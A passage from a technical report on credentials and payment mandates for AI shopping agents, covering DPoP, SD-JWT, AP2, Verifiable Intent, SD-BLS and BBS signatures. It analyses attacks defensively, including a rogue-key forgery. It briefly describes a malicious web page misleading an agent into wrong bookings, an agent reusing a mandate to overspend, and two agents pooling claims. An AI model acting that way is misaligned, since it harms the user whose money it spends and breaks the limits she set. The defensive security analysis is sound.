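The proof does not cover the body of the request, where the agent puts the dates and the number of rooms. Within the time window, the thief could therefore attach the captured proof to a booking for five rooms. If the service keeps a list of used `jti` values, it will reject his request when the real one arrives first. But an attacker who controls a proxy that decrypts the traffic can hold back the real request and send an altered one in its place.

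Fett and colleagues left the request body out of the proof to keep DPoP simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to protect the body. They allow services to add fields to the proof, so a hotel could require a hash of the body. The proof also doesn't cover the search terms in a web address, and neither does a minimal Web Bot Auth signature.

A thief who has both the token and the private key can sign as many new proofs as he likes, with any nonce the hotel sends. DPoP might therefore not have prevented the Drift theft. The attackers were inside the systems where Drift kept its tokens, and they could have taken the keys too if they had been stored there. If a hardware module had held the keys and never released them, the attackers could have signed requests only while they had access to Drift's systems. They could still have signed some then to use later, unless Salesforce required nonces.

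Even a perfectly protected key does not prevent harm from a misled model. If a malicious web page persuades the agent to book the wrong room, Tern's program will sign that request like any other.

If Tern used the same key at the hotel and the search API, the two services could also match their records, even if they had different account numbers for Inês. Tern can avoid this by creating a separate key for each service, since DPoP lets the client choose its own keys.

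Changing the key at a single service can be harder. Software that has no credentials of its own at the authorisation server, such as an app on Inês's phone, has to keep the same key for as long as it uses its refresh token, or Inês has to approve access again. Tern's servers can hold their own credentials, and the standard does not tie the refresh tokens of such software to the key, so they can use a new key each time they renew the access token. The hotel will still recognise Inês by her guest number even if the key changes.

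### One program, many running copies

The `client_id` in the hotel's token identifies Tern's software, which may be running as thousands of processes. The IETF's OAuth group and its group on the identity of running software discussed this in a joint session at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026. According to Flanagan, people who work on these standards have not always been precise about whether a client identifier means a piece of software or one running instance of it. She gives the example of an agent that creates a subagent for part of a task, and asks what the service dealing with the subagent needs to know.

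If each process creates its own DPoP key, the hotel can tell the processes apart by their key thumbprints and block one that keeps sending faulty bookings without blocking the rest of Tern's customers. If all the processes share one key, the hotel can't use it to tell them apart, and a thief who extracts the key from one process can use it with tokens stolen from any of the others.

Separate keys are therefore safer, but their effect on privacy depends on how long a process lasts. If Tern starts a new process for each trip, the key disappears when the trip is booked. If it keeps one process running for Inês all year and uses the same key everywhere, that key becomes an identifier for her. Flanagan is particularly worried about such identifiers, which services exchange to establish trust in an agent and can then use to track the person behind it.

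The thumbprint can be meaningless to the hotel, because Tern can keep a private record of which process used which key. If a booking goes wrong, the hotel can send Tern the thumbprint, and Tern can look up the process that made the booking.

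## Verifiable Intent and AP2: payment mandates that show each party a part

The hotel learns from an OAuth token that Inês lets Tern's software reserve rooms, but not whether she agreed to pay €140 for this room. Her bank, which has to release the money, learns nothing from the token. A payment mandate is meant to inform both the hotel and the bank. Inês signs limits on what her agent may buy and how much it may pay, and the agent later proves that a particular purchase stays within them.

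Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) specifies a chain of credentials from the card provider to the customer and from the customer to the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, sets out which company must check which mandate during a purchase. AP2's current rules are in version 0.2 of its *Agentic Payment Protocol*. Under both specifications, the hotel receives one part of the permission and the payment companies receive another. Both use SD-JWT, the format in which an issuer signs salted hashes of attributes instead of the attributes themselves.

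### Inside an SD-JWT

Suppose the issuer puts the agent's ten attributes into an SD-JWT.

1. For each attribute that the agent may want to hide, the issuer picks a random salt and writes salt, name and value together, for example `["Xq7c...", "country", "Portugal"]`. This line is a disclosure.
2. It hashes each disclosure.
3. It lists the hashes in shuffled order, adds the attributes that must stay visible, and signs the result.
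4. It gives the agent the signed part and all the disclosures.

The expiry date and the agent's public key stay visible, because every service needs them to check the credential. That leaves eight hashes:

```
"exp":  1798761599        (the end of 31 December 2026)
"cnf":  (the agent's public key)
"_sd":  ["a91e...", "0c5d...", "77b2...", and five more]
```

To show the hotel search API only the country, the agent sends the signed part and one disclosure, joined by tildes in a single string, as Proof's *SD-JWT VC Format* shows. The API checks the issuer's signature, hashes the disclosure and looks for the result in the list. It finds `a91e...` and accepts "Portugal". It cannot work out the other seven attributes without their salts, but it can count them. To disguise the count, Fett and colleagues let the issuer add decoys, which are hashes of random numbers.

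The agent then signs a short key-binding token, so that nobody else can use the presentation:

```
"aud":      "https://search.example"
"nonce":    "c41f..."
"iat":      1796461200
"sd_hash":  "5fd0..."
```

The API checks this signature with the public key in `cnf`. The audience, nonce and time work as they do in a DPoP proof. `sd_hash` is a hash of the signed part together with the disclosures the agent chose to send. Without it, a thief who found the disclosure of Inês's name in the hotel's records could add it to a presentation meant to show only her country.

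### What single-use copies cost

The hashes, signature and public key are the same in every presentation, so services can use them to link the agent's visits. The agent can't replace the hashes by choosing new salts, because the new hashes would not be on the signed list.

Single-use copies prevent this matching, and signing them takes the issuer little computing time. An agent that makes four purchases a week needs 208 copies a year, so an issuer with a million customers would sign 208 million. At 20,000 signatures a second, one processor core could sign a year's copies in about three hours.

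Managing the copies is harder. Each has its own private key, which the holder must store safely. The holder must also return to the issuer for more copies, so the issuer learns how quickly she uses them. If she loses her phone, the issuer has to cancel every unused copy instead of one credential. An agent that runs out of copies while the issuer is offline must either stop buying or reuse a copy, which makes it recognisable.

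The revealed attributes can also undo the benefit of using separate copies of a credential. In AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a sample card credential reveals the card's last four digits, its network and a `credential_id`. If the issuer put the same `credential_id` in every copy, two shops could use it to match their records, even if the customer gave each a different copy.

### Three signatures for one hotel room

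On 1 December Inês asks her agent to book a double room in Lisbon for at most €200, at any of three hotels she likes. Under Mastercard's specification, three parties sign in turn.

1. Her bank has already signed a credential that contains her email address, the last four digits of her card, the card scheme and her phone's public key. It lasts about a year.
2. Inês approves the limits, and her phone signs two mandates. The checkout mandate lists the rooms and hotels she accepts. The payment mandate sets the €200 limit and names the card. Both contain the agent's public key, and they last between 24 hours and 30 days.
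3. On 5 December the agent finds a room for €140 and the hotel signs a checkout, a record of the room, dates and price. The agent signs two messages, one that sends the final checkout to the hotel and one that sends the payment details to the card network. These last about five minutes.

Each layer contains the public key for checking the next one. The hotel uses the bank's key to check the credential, the phone's key from the credential to check the mandate, and the agent's key from the mandate to check the order. The hotel needs only the bank's key beforehand.

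The agent also puts a hash of the hotel's signed checkout in both of its messages, so no one can attach the approved payment to another €140 booking. Unlike a DPoP proof, the hash also protects the details of the order, because it no longer matches if a thief changes one room to five.

In step 2, AP2 requires predictable code, rather than a language model, to show Inês the terms and obtain her consent. AP2 treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker, and a misled model could describe one purchase and have her sign another.

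### When Inês approves the final price

The purchase above uses what Mastercard calls autonomous mode. In immediate mode, Inês would wait until the agent had found a room, then sign the final order herself.

| | Immediate | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| What Inês signs | the exact room and price | limits on the room and price |
| How long her signature lasts | about 15 minutes | 24 hours to 30 days |
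| What the agent does | forwards what she signed | chooses the room and signs the order |
| Agent's key in the mandate | no | yes |
| Layers | two | three |

Immediate mode reveals less because the mandate contains only the purchase itself, with no €200 limit or list of other hotels to hide. But Inês has to be available when the agent finds the room, and if she is, according to AP2, an ordinary checkout page can often do the same job.

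A purchase can also switch from autonomous to immediate. If the hotel cannot tell whether the room meets Inês's conditions, it can return an error and ask for her direct approval, as AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes. The agent then shows her the final order to sign.

### What the hotel, the card network and the bank learn

Each company needs the part of the mandate that it has to check. The table shows what each company learns from an autonomous purchase if the agent reveals nothing more and the companies do not share their parts.

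| | Hotel | Card network | Inês's bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room and dates | yes | no | no |
| Price and the hotel's name | yes | yes | yes |
| €200 limit | no | yes | yes |
| Names of the other two hotels | no | no | no |
| Agent's public key | yes | yes | yes |

The bank also knows who Inês is, because it issued her card and her credential. In revka, an independent implementation of the format, the network's final message contains the card, the amount, the payee and the hash of the checkout.

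Hiding the €200 limit can save Inês money, since a hotel that knew it could ask for €195. But the limit stays hidden from the hotel only if a separate company processes its card payments. Under AP2, the processor also checks the payment mandate and its limits, and a merchant may be its own processor. A large hotel chain that processes its own payments would therefore learn the limit. It would already have signed the €140 checkout by then, so it couldn't raise the price of this booking, but it could keep the figure and use it to price her next one.

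The hotel can also infer how many of its competitors Inês would have accepted, unless decoy hashes obscure the number. The mandate contains one hash for each hotel she accepts, and the agent reveals only the entry for the hotel it has chosen. That hotel sees two more hashes, which suggests two other acceptable hotels.

The network might guess the room from the hash. A hotel sells few kinds of room, so the network could collect signed checkouts for common bookings, hash them and compare the results with that hash. This works if the hotel's signing method always produces the same signature for the same text. AP2 therefore forbids such methods and suggests ECDSA, which normally uses a new random number for each signature. But some software runs ECDSA without that randomness, and a hotel using such software would need to put something else unpredictable in the checkout, such as a random order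 number.

Every service that checks the chain must receive the bank's signature and the phone's public key, whatever else the agent withholds. A hotel and a pharmacy that compared records could use either one to recognise Inês for about a year. Single-use copies of the credential would prevent this only if her phone also signed a separate mandate for each shop, with a different key each time.

AP2 also permits an arrangement in which the customer needs no credential. Tern obtains Inês's consent and signs the mandate with its own key. If Tern uses the same key for all its customers, the hotel cannot recognise her by it. However, every hotel must decide whether to trust each agent company, including Tern. Anyone who stole Tern's signing key could also create mandates for purchases that no customer had approved.

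Free text can reveal more than any of these fields. In revka, the checkout mandate has an optional field for a summary of the user's prompt. If Tern filled it in and showed it to the hotel, the hotel might read that Inês is coming to Lisbon for a job interview.

### Conditions that a computer can check

The hotel can check from the mandate that the order contains a double room, but not that the room is quiet. Mastercard separates conditions that software can enforce, such as the amount, the merchant and the payee, from descriptions such as brand, colour and size, which are only informational. If Inês asked for a quiet room and the agent booked one above a bar, the purchase would still pass the checks.

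AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two kinds of condition, on the permitted merchants and on the items. Items can be hard to check when one item could satisfy more than one request. Suppose Inês also books for a friend, and her mandate asks for one room that may be a double or a twin and another that must be a double. The order contains one double and one twin. A program that assigned the double to the flexible request would have no double left for the other and would wrongly refuse the order. AP2 suggests using maximum flow, a standard algorithm that works out all the assignments together and so matches each room to the right request.

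AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight conditions on the payment:

- the range for the amount
- a total budget across several payments
- how often the agent may use the mandate again
- who may receive the money
- which card or other means of payment the agent may use
- which company may start the payment, if it is a bank transfer
- the date of the payment
- the checkout mandate that the payment belongs to

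A service must refuse a mandate that contains any condition it does not recognise. This stops a hotel from ignoring a limit that Inês signed, but it makes new conditions hard to introduce, because agents can't use them until the services they deal with have updated their software. *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), a proposed extension with the same name as Mastercard's specification, points out that the existing conditions describe the transaction and not its surroundings. It would let a mandate require, for example, that a venue is open when the agent buys.

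### An agent that spends a mandate twice

An outsider gains little by copying the agent's order. In AP2's sample, the agent's message contains an audience, a nonce and a time, and the hotel's checkout has its own order number. If the thief sends the order again, he asks the hotel to complete a booking that it has already completed. He cannot write a new order, because he lacks the agent's private key. (The audience in the sample is simply the word "merchant", which would not distinguish one hotel from another. A real agent should name the hotel.)

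The agent itself has the key, so it could use the same mandate to book a €140 room at each of two hotels. Each hotel would see a valid chain and a hotel that Inês approved, but neither could see the other's booking.

AP2 forbids the agent from presenting a mandate again unless it receives a signed rejection. Tern's program can enforce this rule even when the model is misled. But the rule can't be relied on if an attacker controls the program, and AP2 treats that as possible.

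The card network is in a better position because it receives both payments. If it records the mandates it receives, it can recognise this one by its hashes and refuse the second payment. AP2 acknowledges that budgets and limits on repeated use require such tracking. The repeated hashes that let shops recognise Inês therefore also let the network stop her agent from overspending.

### What a valid mandate leaves open

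A valid chain shows that Inês set certain limits and that the agent stayed within them, but not that the agent chose well. Every signature would be valid even if the agent booked the worst double room under €200. Pico (2026), in *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer*, reports that Mastercard's specification identifies this gap and reserves a field for evidence about the agent. The gap is real, although Pico writes for a company that wants to sell such evidence.

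Mastercard also leaves out how companies create and protect keys, how customers enrol and how anyone settles a dispute. The last omission matters because one of the main reasons to have mandates is to provide evidence for disputes. AP2 does describe how an investigator can combine the two mandates with signed receipts from the hotel and the payment processor, and check that all of them refer to the same purchase. This would show Inês's bank the room and dates that the payment mandate had hidden. But AP2 doesn't specify who pays if the agent made a mistake, how long companies must keep the records or how the bank obtains them.

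AP2 also does not define how one agent passes a mandate to another. If Tern wants Gull's agent to make the booking, Inês could sign a new mandate that contains Gull's key. The hotel would then see that key and the rest of the chain. By contrast, some credentials based on BBS signatures can prove that a chain is valid without showing its links.

Privacy also depends on how Tern writes its software. AP2 requires the agent to reveal only what the service needs for its checks, but version 0.2 has no language in which a hotel can state what it needs, so the agent has to work this out for each order. A cautious programmer may make the agent reveal too much, because an order that reveals too little will fail.

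### The FIDO Alliance, and how far the systems are in use

On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, announced that its members would develop an industry standard starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, the specifications from Google and Mastercard. Its Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will write the specifications for purchases by agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026). A new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, will work on how users delegate actions to agents more generally.

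Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates the parties and Verifiable Intent as the layer that provides the evidence. In practice they overlap, because AP2's documents also define signed mandates, conditions, a key for the agent and evidence for disputes. Unless the working group chooses one set of definitions or keeps the two compatible, a hotel may have to support both.

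Adoption depends on merchants too, since they have to sign their checkouts. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* adds this requirement to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for shops and shopping agents. When a shop and an agent both use the extension, the shop must sign its prices and items, and the agent's platform must supply the mandates.

There is little evidence of live use. Mastercard released Verifiable Intent on 5 March 2026, with sample code, and its repository still listed it as draft version 0.1 in April. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) promised to build it into Agent Pay, Mastercard's service for purchases by agents, "in the coming months". PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys* reports that Target and Walmart had already brought their checkouts into Google's AI assistant, but with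 existing authentication methods. Pico called Verifiable Intent "live in production" in April, but the examples in that post are a Mastercard payment with HSBC in Hong Kong and services built on Visa's separate scheme, and Pico does not say that any of them used Verifiable Intent. For AP2, Google has published sample programs that make card and digital currency payments, which developers can run without a real customer or shop.

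## SD-BLS: one-time proofs of single claims

One issuer signature covers all the attributes in an SD-JWT, so services that compare records can use it to match Inês's visits. In *SD-BLS*, Roio, Selvaggini and colleagues (2024) proposed that the issuer sign each attribute separately, as a "claim", so that the agent can show one without sending anything that belongs to the others. They also let the holder alter the signature for each presentation, which is meant to prevent replay.

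The proposal comes from research on digital identity for people, with driving licences, diplomas and membership cards as examples. It does not discuss AI agents, but the agent's credential is also a list of signed attributes, so the method would apply to it.

### Pairings and BLS signatures

SD-BLS uses BLS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Lynn and Shacham. If two parties sign the same message, anyone can add their signatures together and verify the sum against the sum of their public keys.

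The signatures and public keys are points on elliptic curves. A computer can add two points, or multiply a point by a whole number. It cannot feasibly work backwards from the result to the number, if the number is large enough. A pairing, written *e*, takes one point from each of two groups and returns a value. A multiplier can move from one point to the other without changing that value:

```
e(3·P, Q) = e(P, 3·Q)
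```

The issuer has a secret number *a* and publishes the point A = a·G, where G is a fixed public point. To sign a message, the issuer hashes it to a point U and computes a·U. A service checks that e(A, U) equals e(G, a·U), which holds because e gives the same result whether *a* multiplies its first input or its second.

Ordinary numbers follow the same rule if multiplication takes the place of the pairing. Let G be 2 and the issuer's secret 3, so that its public key is 6. If the message hashes to 5, the signature is 3 × 5 = 15. The service computes 6 × 5 and 2 × 15, gets 30 both times, and accepts. (With ordinary numbers, anyone could divide 6 by 2 and find the secret. On the curves nobody can feasibly do that division.)

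Pairings are slow to compute. The draft specification *BLS Signatures* (Boneh, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking a BLS signature takes 2,700 microseconds on a typical laptop, compared with 79 microseconds for ECDSA, the more common kind.

### One signature for each claim

To sign the claim "over 18 = yes", the issuer takes these steps:

1. It creates a new key pair for this claim alone, called the revocation key. The secret half is *rev* and the public half is *r*.
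2. It computes H, a hash of the claim's text together with *r*.
3. It signs H and *r* with its own secret key, signs them again with *rev*, and adds the two signatures. The sum is σ.
4. It gives the agent H, *r*, σ and the text. It keeps H and *rev* in case it has to revoke the claim.

A service checks σ against the sum of the issuer's public key and *r*. In the small example, let *rev* be 4, so *r* is 8. The second signature is 4 × 5 = 20, and σ is 15 + 20 = 35. The service computes (6 + 8) × 5 and 2 × 35 and gets 70 for both.

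Roio and colleagues call the simplest presentation a basic proof. The agent sends H, *r* and σ, and adds the text only if it wants the service to read the claim. Without the text, the service learns that the issuer signed something, but not what. The researchers call this a proof of possession, although it does not prove that the sender has a private key.

Leaving the text out could be useful in a dispute. The agent might give the hotel a proof of Inês's name claim without the name, and reveal the name later if she damages the room. The hotel could then hash the name with *r* and compare the result with the H it kept. Until then, however, the hotel could not tell whether the proof was for her name or another claim, such as the expiry date.

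If the text has few possible values, the hotel may not have to wait for a dispute, because it has *r* and can hash each value. Roio and colleagues therefore recommend the equivalent of a salt, a random value that the issuer adds to each claim's text and the holder reveals only with the text.

Roio and colleagues acknowledge that basic proofs have no protection against replay. The hotel receives the same values that the agent would send to any other service, so it can forward them to another service and pose as Inês's agent.

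### Adding a session key

In a one-time proof, the agent never sends σ itself. It creates a new key pair for the presentation, the session key, and writes a session string *t*, which might contain an expiry time or the name of the service. Then it makes two signatures with the session key:

- It signs H and *r*, the same message that the issuer signed, and adds the result to σ. The sum is σ′.
- It signs H, *r*, σ′, *t* and the session public key together.

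It sends all of these values except σ and the session secret. The service reads *t*, checks the second signature with the session public key, and checks σ′ against the sum of three public keys. Writing *s* for the session secret, S for the session public key and R for the point *r*, the check works as follows:

```
e(A + R + S, U) = e((a + rev + s)·G, U)
                = e(G, (a + rev + s)·U)
                = e(G, σ′)
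```

If the session secret is 6 in the small example, its public key is 12 and its signature on the claim is 30, so σ′ is 35 + 30 = 65. The service computes (6 + 8 + 12) × 5 and 2 × 65, and both are 130.

The hotel cannot recover σ from σ′, because it would have to subtract a signature that it can't produce without the agent's session secret. It could add a session key of its own, and σ′ would still pass against the longer sum of keys. But it would also need a new second signature that passes against the two session keys combined, which it can't make without the agent's session secret. A dishonest hotel therefore can't turn the proof it received into a new one for another hotel.

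### Sending the same one-time proof twice

The mathematics does not prevent someone from using a "one-time proof" more than once. Suppose that at 9:00 the agent sends the hotel a proof that Inês is over 18, with the session string "expires 9:01". A thief who copies the proof can send it to the same hotel at 9:00:20, and every check will pass again because none of the values has changed. He can also send it to a second hotel, because the string names no audience.

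The agent could add the hotel's name to the string, and the second hotel should refuse the copy. This works only if services check the name and agree on how to write it, and Roio and colleagues leave the format open. To stop the second use at the first hotel, that hotel has to send a nonce for the agent to put in the string, or keep a list of the session keys it has already seen. The agent chooses the string, so a hotel that wants a nonce must require it.

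The string is also not tied to the booking unless the agent includes a hash of the order in it. Without the hash, a thief who intercepts the proof before it arrives can attach it to a different order, such as one for five rooms.

A more serious weakness is that anyone who has H, *r* and σ can make as many one-time proofs as they like, by creating their own session keys and answering whatever nonce the hotel sends. This is possible because the issuer's signature does not cover any key that belongs to the holder. The signed claim is therefore a bearer token, whereas someone who steals an SD-JWT with key binding also needs the private key to use it. An attacker who copied Tern's database, as the Drift attackers copied tokens, could use every claim in it.

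Sending even one basic proof to a careless or dishonest service also exposes the agent's claim permanently, because the proof contains the same three values. Tern would have to make sure its program never sends one. Keeping the values in secure hardware would help, but Roio and colleagues reported in 2024 that secure hardware on Android and Apple phones did not support this kind of signature.

### Forging a claim

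A flaw in the check lets someone forge a claim without stealing anything. The service adds *r*, which the sender supplies, to the issuer's public key, so a forger can choose an *r* that cancels the key.

Suppose the forger wants the claim "spending limit = €10,000". He picks a secret, say 9, whose public key is 18. The issuer's public key is 6, so he sets *r* to 18 − 6 = 12. He hashes his claim with this *r* and gets a point, say 7, then sends 9 × 7 = 63 as the signature. The service computes (6 + 12) × 7 and 2 × 63. Both are 126, so it accepts a claim the issuer never signed. The forger can then turn this claim into a one-time proof in the usual way.

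Boneh, Drijvers and Neven (2018), in *BLS Multi-Signatures With Public-Key Aggregation*, call this the rogue public-key attack, a known danger whenever a verifier adds up keys over the same message. A dishonest holder can pass verification by picking *r* first and building the claim around it. Roio and colleagues write that verification will fail if he supplies a wrong *r*, which is true when he changes the *r* of a genuine claim but not in this case.

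The usual repair is to require evidence that somebody knows the secret behind each key. The draft specification by Boneh and colleagues requires this for every public key in such a sum, and warns that the method is otherwise not secure against forgery. In SD-BLS, the issuer could sign *r* with *rev* and give the agent that signature to send with each proof. The forger could not produce such a signature for his *r*, because he doesn't know its secret. The session key doesn't need this, because the agent already signs with it.

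### Two agents that pool their claims

Even with the repair, the hotel cannot tell whether two claims belong to the same agent. Suppose another customer's agent has permission to pay but a limit of only €50. Inês's agent passes it a copy of the claim for her €600 limit, either because a malicious web page misled Inês's agent or because the two agents are working together. The other agent then presents its own permission to pay with the €600 limit. Both claims are genuine, and nothing in them shows the issuer gave them to different agents.

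This would matter less for a diploma and a driving licence, which are often valid on their own, but an agent's attributes limit one another. A €600 spending limit only makes sense alongside the person whose money it is and the actions she has allowed.

The issuer could prevent some pooling by putting attributes that belong together into one claim, such as "may reserve and pay, up to €600, until 31 December". The agent would then have to reveal all of them or none. The issuer could instead write the same agent number into every claim, but any two services that read the number could match their records. BBS signatures avoid both problems by covering all the attributes together while letting the agent hide some.

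### When services can match their records

Roio and colleagues compare SD-BLS with SD-JWT and with BBS+, a variant of BBS signatures:

| | SD-BLS | SD-JWT | BBS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services cannot match two presentations of the same claim | no | no | yes |
| Services cannot match presentations of different claims | yes | no | yes |
| Revocation does not identify the holder | yes | in progress | in progress |
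| Revocation needs several parties to agree | yes | no | no |

The first two rows determine how much privacy the agent gains. If it shows only Inês's country to the search API on Monday and only her name to the hotel on Tuesday, the two companies receive different values for H, *r* and the signature. They cannot use the credential to match the visits, which they could do with an SD-JWT.

If the hotel also asks for her country, it receives the same H and *r* as the search API did, because the new session key changes σ′ but not these two values. The companies can then connect Monday's searches to her name. A single claim that every service asks for is enough to link her sessions, and the expiry date is an obvious candidate. The issuer could avoid the need for a separate expiry claim by writing an expiry date into each claim.

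### Revoking a claim

To revoke a claim, the issuer publishes the claim's H and *rev*. A service that receives a proof looks for H in the published list and, if H is there, checks that *rev* is the secret behind *r*. The list contains no names, and the issuer can revoke the €600 limit while leaving the claim about Inês's country valid.

The list still lets a hotel that kept H from a summer booking check in the autumn whether the issuer has since revoked the claim. If the issuer revokes all ten of the agent's claims at once, anyone watching the list will see ten new entries together. Companies that had each seen a different claim could then guess that the claims belonged to one agent, unless the issuer mixed in revocations from other credentials.

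Each entry in the revocation list takes 64 bytes and contains H and *rev*. Publishing *rev* alone would take about 32 bytes, but a service would then have to compute the public key for every entry before it could look for a match, which takes longer as the list grows. Looking up H takes practically the same time whatever the list's length. In tests by Roio and colleagues, checking a claim took about 27 milliseconds with both 20,000 and 120,000 revocations. The quick lookup depends on H being the same in every presentation, which also makes the agent recognisable.

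Roio and colleagues also worry about corrupt issuers, such as a government that cancels the identity documents of journalists or activists. They propose threshold revocation, in which a set number of organisations must agree to revoke a credential. A separate party, the dealer, creates *rev* and splits it into shares.

Suppose that *rev* is 4 and that any two of three organisations should be able to revoke. The dealer draws a straight line that starts at height 4 and rises by a secret amount, say 3, at each step. It gives the first organisation the height after one step (7), the second the height after two (10) and the third the height after three (13). Any two of these heights determine the line, and so its starting height, but one alone does not. The dealer also publishes proofs that let the organisations check that their shares are genuine.

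The dealer knows all of *rev* when it creates the shares, and Roio and colleagues concede that a dishonest dealer could revoke the claim alone by publishing it. Threshold revocation also takes time, which is a problem for an agent. If someone copies Inês's claims, only revocation can stop him before the claims expire, and he can keep spending until enough organisations have agreed to it.

Roio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had designed privacy-preserving revocation for the EU's planned identity wallet or for BBS+, but this is now out of date for the wallet. Its specifications now include anonymous credentials and name four ways to revoke them privately, according to *Comparing Privacy-Preserving Revocation for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026). Flamini, Lehmann and colleagues tested all four on servers and a smartphone, and none was best in every respect.

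### What it would cost an agent

A signed claim takes 177 bytes and a proof takes 322. On this curve, two public keys of 96 bytes each, two signatures of 48 bytes each and a 32-byte hash add up to 320 bytes, so including a session string with the hotel's address and a nonce would make the proof longer.

Each check took 27 milliseconds on the old Intel processor that Roio and colleagues used, so one core could check about 37 claims a second. For a hotel, the processing time would be negligible. A search API with 10,000 customers who each made their full 1,000 searches a day would need at least four such cores to check one claim per search.

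Roio and colleagues built SD-BLS on Zenroom, their own software for running cryptography, and published the code. By July 2025, developers were adding a zero-knowledge proof system called Longfellow to the Zenroom wallet and had a working Android app, according to W3C CCG's *CCG Weekly 2025-07-08* (2025), the minutes of a web standards group.

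## BBS signatures: showing chosen attributes without being recognised

An SD-JWT carries the same issuer signature in every presentation, and an SD-BLS claim carries the same hash. With BBS, the agent sends a zero-knowledge proof that it has the issuer's signature on all ten attributes, never the signature itself, and reveals only the attributes it chooses. Every proof consists of new, random-looking numbers, so the hotel and the search API cannot match their records by comparing proofs, even with the issuer's help.

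BBS is named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, who published the scheme in 2004 as part of a method for signing on behalf of a group. Other cryptographers adapted it to credentials, and Tessaro and Zhu shortened the signature in 2023. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2026) specifies this shorter version for the Crypto Forum Research Group (CFRG), which studies cryptography for internet protocols.

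### One signature over ten attributes

BBS uses pairings, as SD-BLS does. In this section, *x* is the issuer's secret key, G is a fixed public point, and W = x·G is the issuer's public key. The pairing is written *h* because *e* is part of the signature.

The issuer turns each attribute into a number, usually by hashing its text. Each position in the credential has its own public point: H1 for the name, H2 for the country and so on. The issuer then computes:

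```
B = P + d·Q + m1·H1 + m2·H2 + ... + m10·H10
A = B / (x + e)
```

P and Q are two more public points. The number *d* is a hash of values every service will see, including the issuer's public key, the number of attributes and a short text called the issuer header. B is a commitment to all ten attributes, because nobody can feasibly find a different set that gives the same B. The issuer gets *e* by hashing its secret key with the attributes and *d*. Only someone who knows *x* can do the division.

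The signature is the pair (A, e). It takes 80 bytes however many attributes it covers, while ten separately signed SD-BLS claims take 1,770.

This small example uses ordinary numbers and replaces the pairing with multiplication. The credential has two attributes, the operator (4 stands for Tern) and the spending limit (6 stands for €600). Their points are 3 and 2, and P + d·Q equals 6.

```
B = 6 + 4×3 + 6×2 = 30
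A = 30 / (8 + 2)  = 3        (x = 8, e = 2)
```

Anyone who has the signature and all the attributes can compute B and check that h(A, W + e·G) equals h(B, G). If G is 2, then W is 16, and the two sides are 3 × (16 + 4) and 30 × 2, which both equal 60.

The agent can run this check when it receives the credential, but it can't let the hotel do so. The hotel would need every attribute that goes into B, as well as A and *e*, which would identify the credential.

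### Proving the signature without sending it

The agent first disguises A and B. For each presentation it picks two new random numbers, r1 and r2, here 3 and 2:

```
D  = r2·B          = 2×30        = 60
A′ = r1·r2·A       = 3×2×3       = 18
B′ = r1·D − e·A′   = 3×60 − 2×18 = 144
```

If the signature is valid, B′ is *x* times A′. The hotel doesn't know *x*, but it can check this by comparing h(A′, W) with h(B′, G). Here 18 × 16 and 144 × 2 are both 288.

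This check is not enough by itself. Someone who had seen an earlier presentation could multiply its A′ and B′ by the same number and pass. The agent must also prove that it made these values from a signature on the attributes it is disclosing. It does this by proving that it knows secret numbers that satisfy two equations, where r3 is 1/r2:

```
B′                       = r1·D − e·A′
P + d·Q + disclosed part = r3·D − hidden part

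144     = 3×60 − 2×18
6 + 4×3 = ½×60 − 6×2
```

The hotel computes the left side of the second equation itself, using the operator the agent disclosed. On the right side, it knows the points but not the numbers that multiply them.

The proof works like Schnorr's protocol. The agent picks a random mask for each secret and combines the masks in the same way as the secrets. This gives T1 = 5×18 + 20×60 = 1290 and T2 = 9×60 + 11×2 = 562. The agent then computes the challenge by hashing the disclosed attributes together with A′, B′, D, T1, T2, *d* and a text called the presentation header, whereas in Schnorr's protocol the service would send a random challenge. This saves an exchange of messages, and the agent cannot control the result because any change to these values changes the hash. Suppose the challenge is 4.

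| Secret | Value | Mask | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | 2 | 5 | 5 + 4×2 = 13 |
| r1 | 3 | 20 | 20 − 4×3 = 8 |
| r3 | ½ | 9 | 9 − 4×½ = 7 |
| Spending limit | 6 | 11 | 11 + 4×6 = 35 |

The agent sends A′, B′, D, the four responses and the challenge. The hotel works backwards to T1 and T2:

```
T1 = 4×144 + 13×18 + 8×60 = 1290
T2 = 4×18  + 7×60  + 35×2 = 562
```

The hotel then repeats the hash and accepts if it gets 4 again. The 18 in the last line is the part that depends on the operator, 6 + 4×3, where the first 4 is the operator's number. If the agent had claimed to belong to operator 5, the hotel would have used 21, T2 would have been 574 and the hash would not have matched.

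The hotel learns nothing about the limit, because another credential could have produced the same proof. Suppose another Tern customer has a limit of €100, so B is 20, and the issuer's *e* is 12, so A is 1. If that customer's agent picked the random numbers 6 and 3, it would also get D = 60, A′ = 18 and B′ = 6×60 − 12×18 = 144. With suitable masks, its responses would be the same too. Comparing the proof with earlier proofs or with the issuer's files therefore doesn't reveal which customer it came from.

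### What the hotel receives

Suppose the hotel wants to know who operates the agent, what the agent may do and whether the guest is an adult. The agent sends:

```
issuer header:        "travel agent credential, version 1"
presentation header:  audience = https://api.hotel.example
                      nonce = h83k...
attribute 3:          over 18 = yes
attribute 4:          operator = Tern
attribute 6:          permitted actions = search, reserve, pay
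proof:                (496 bytes)
```

It hides Inês's name and country, the model version, the spending limit, the expiry date, the serial number and the agent's public key. The size of the proof follows from what it contains:

| Part of the proof | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| A′, B′ and D | 3 × 48 = 144 |
| Responses for *e*, r1 and r3 | 3 × 32 = 96 |
| Responses for the seven hidden attributes | 7 × 32 = 224 |
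| Challenge | 32 |
| Total | 496 |

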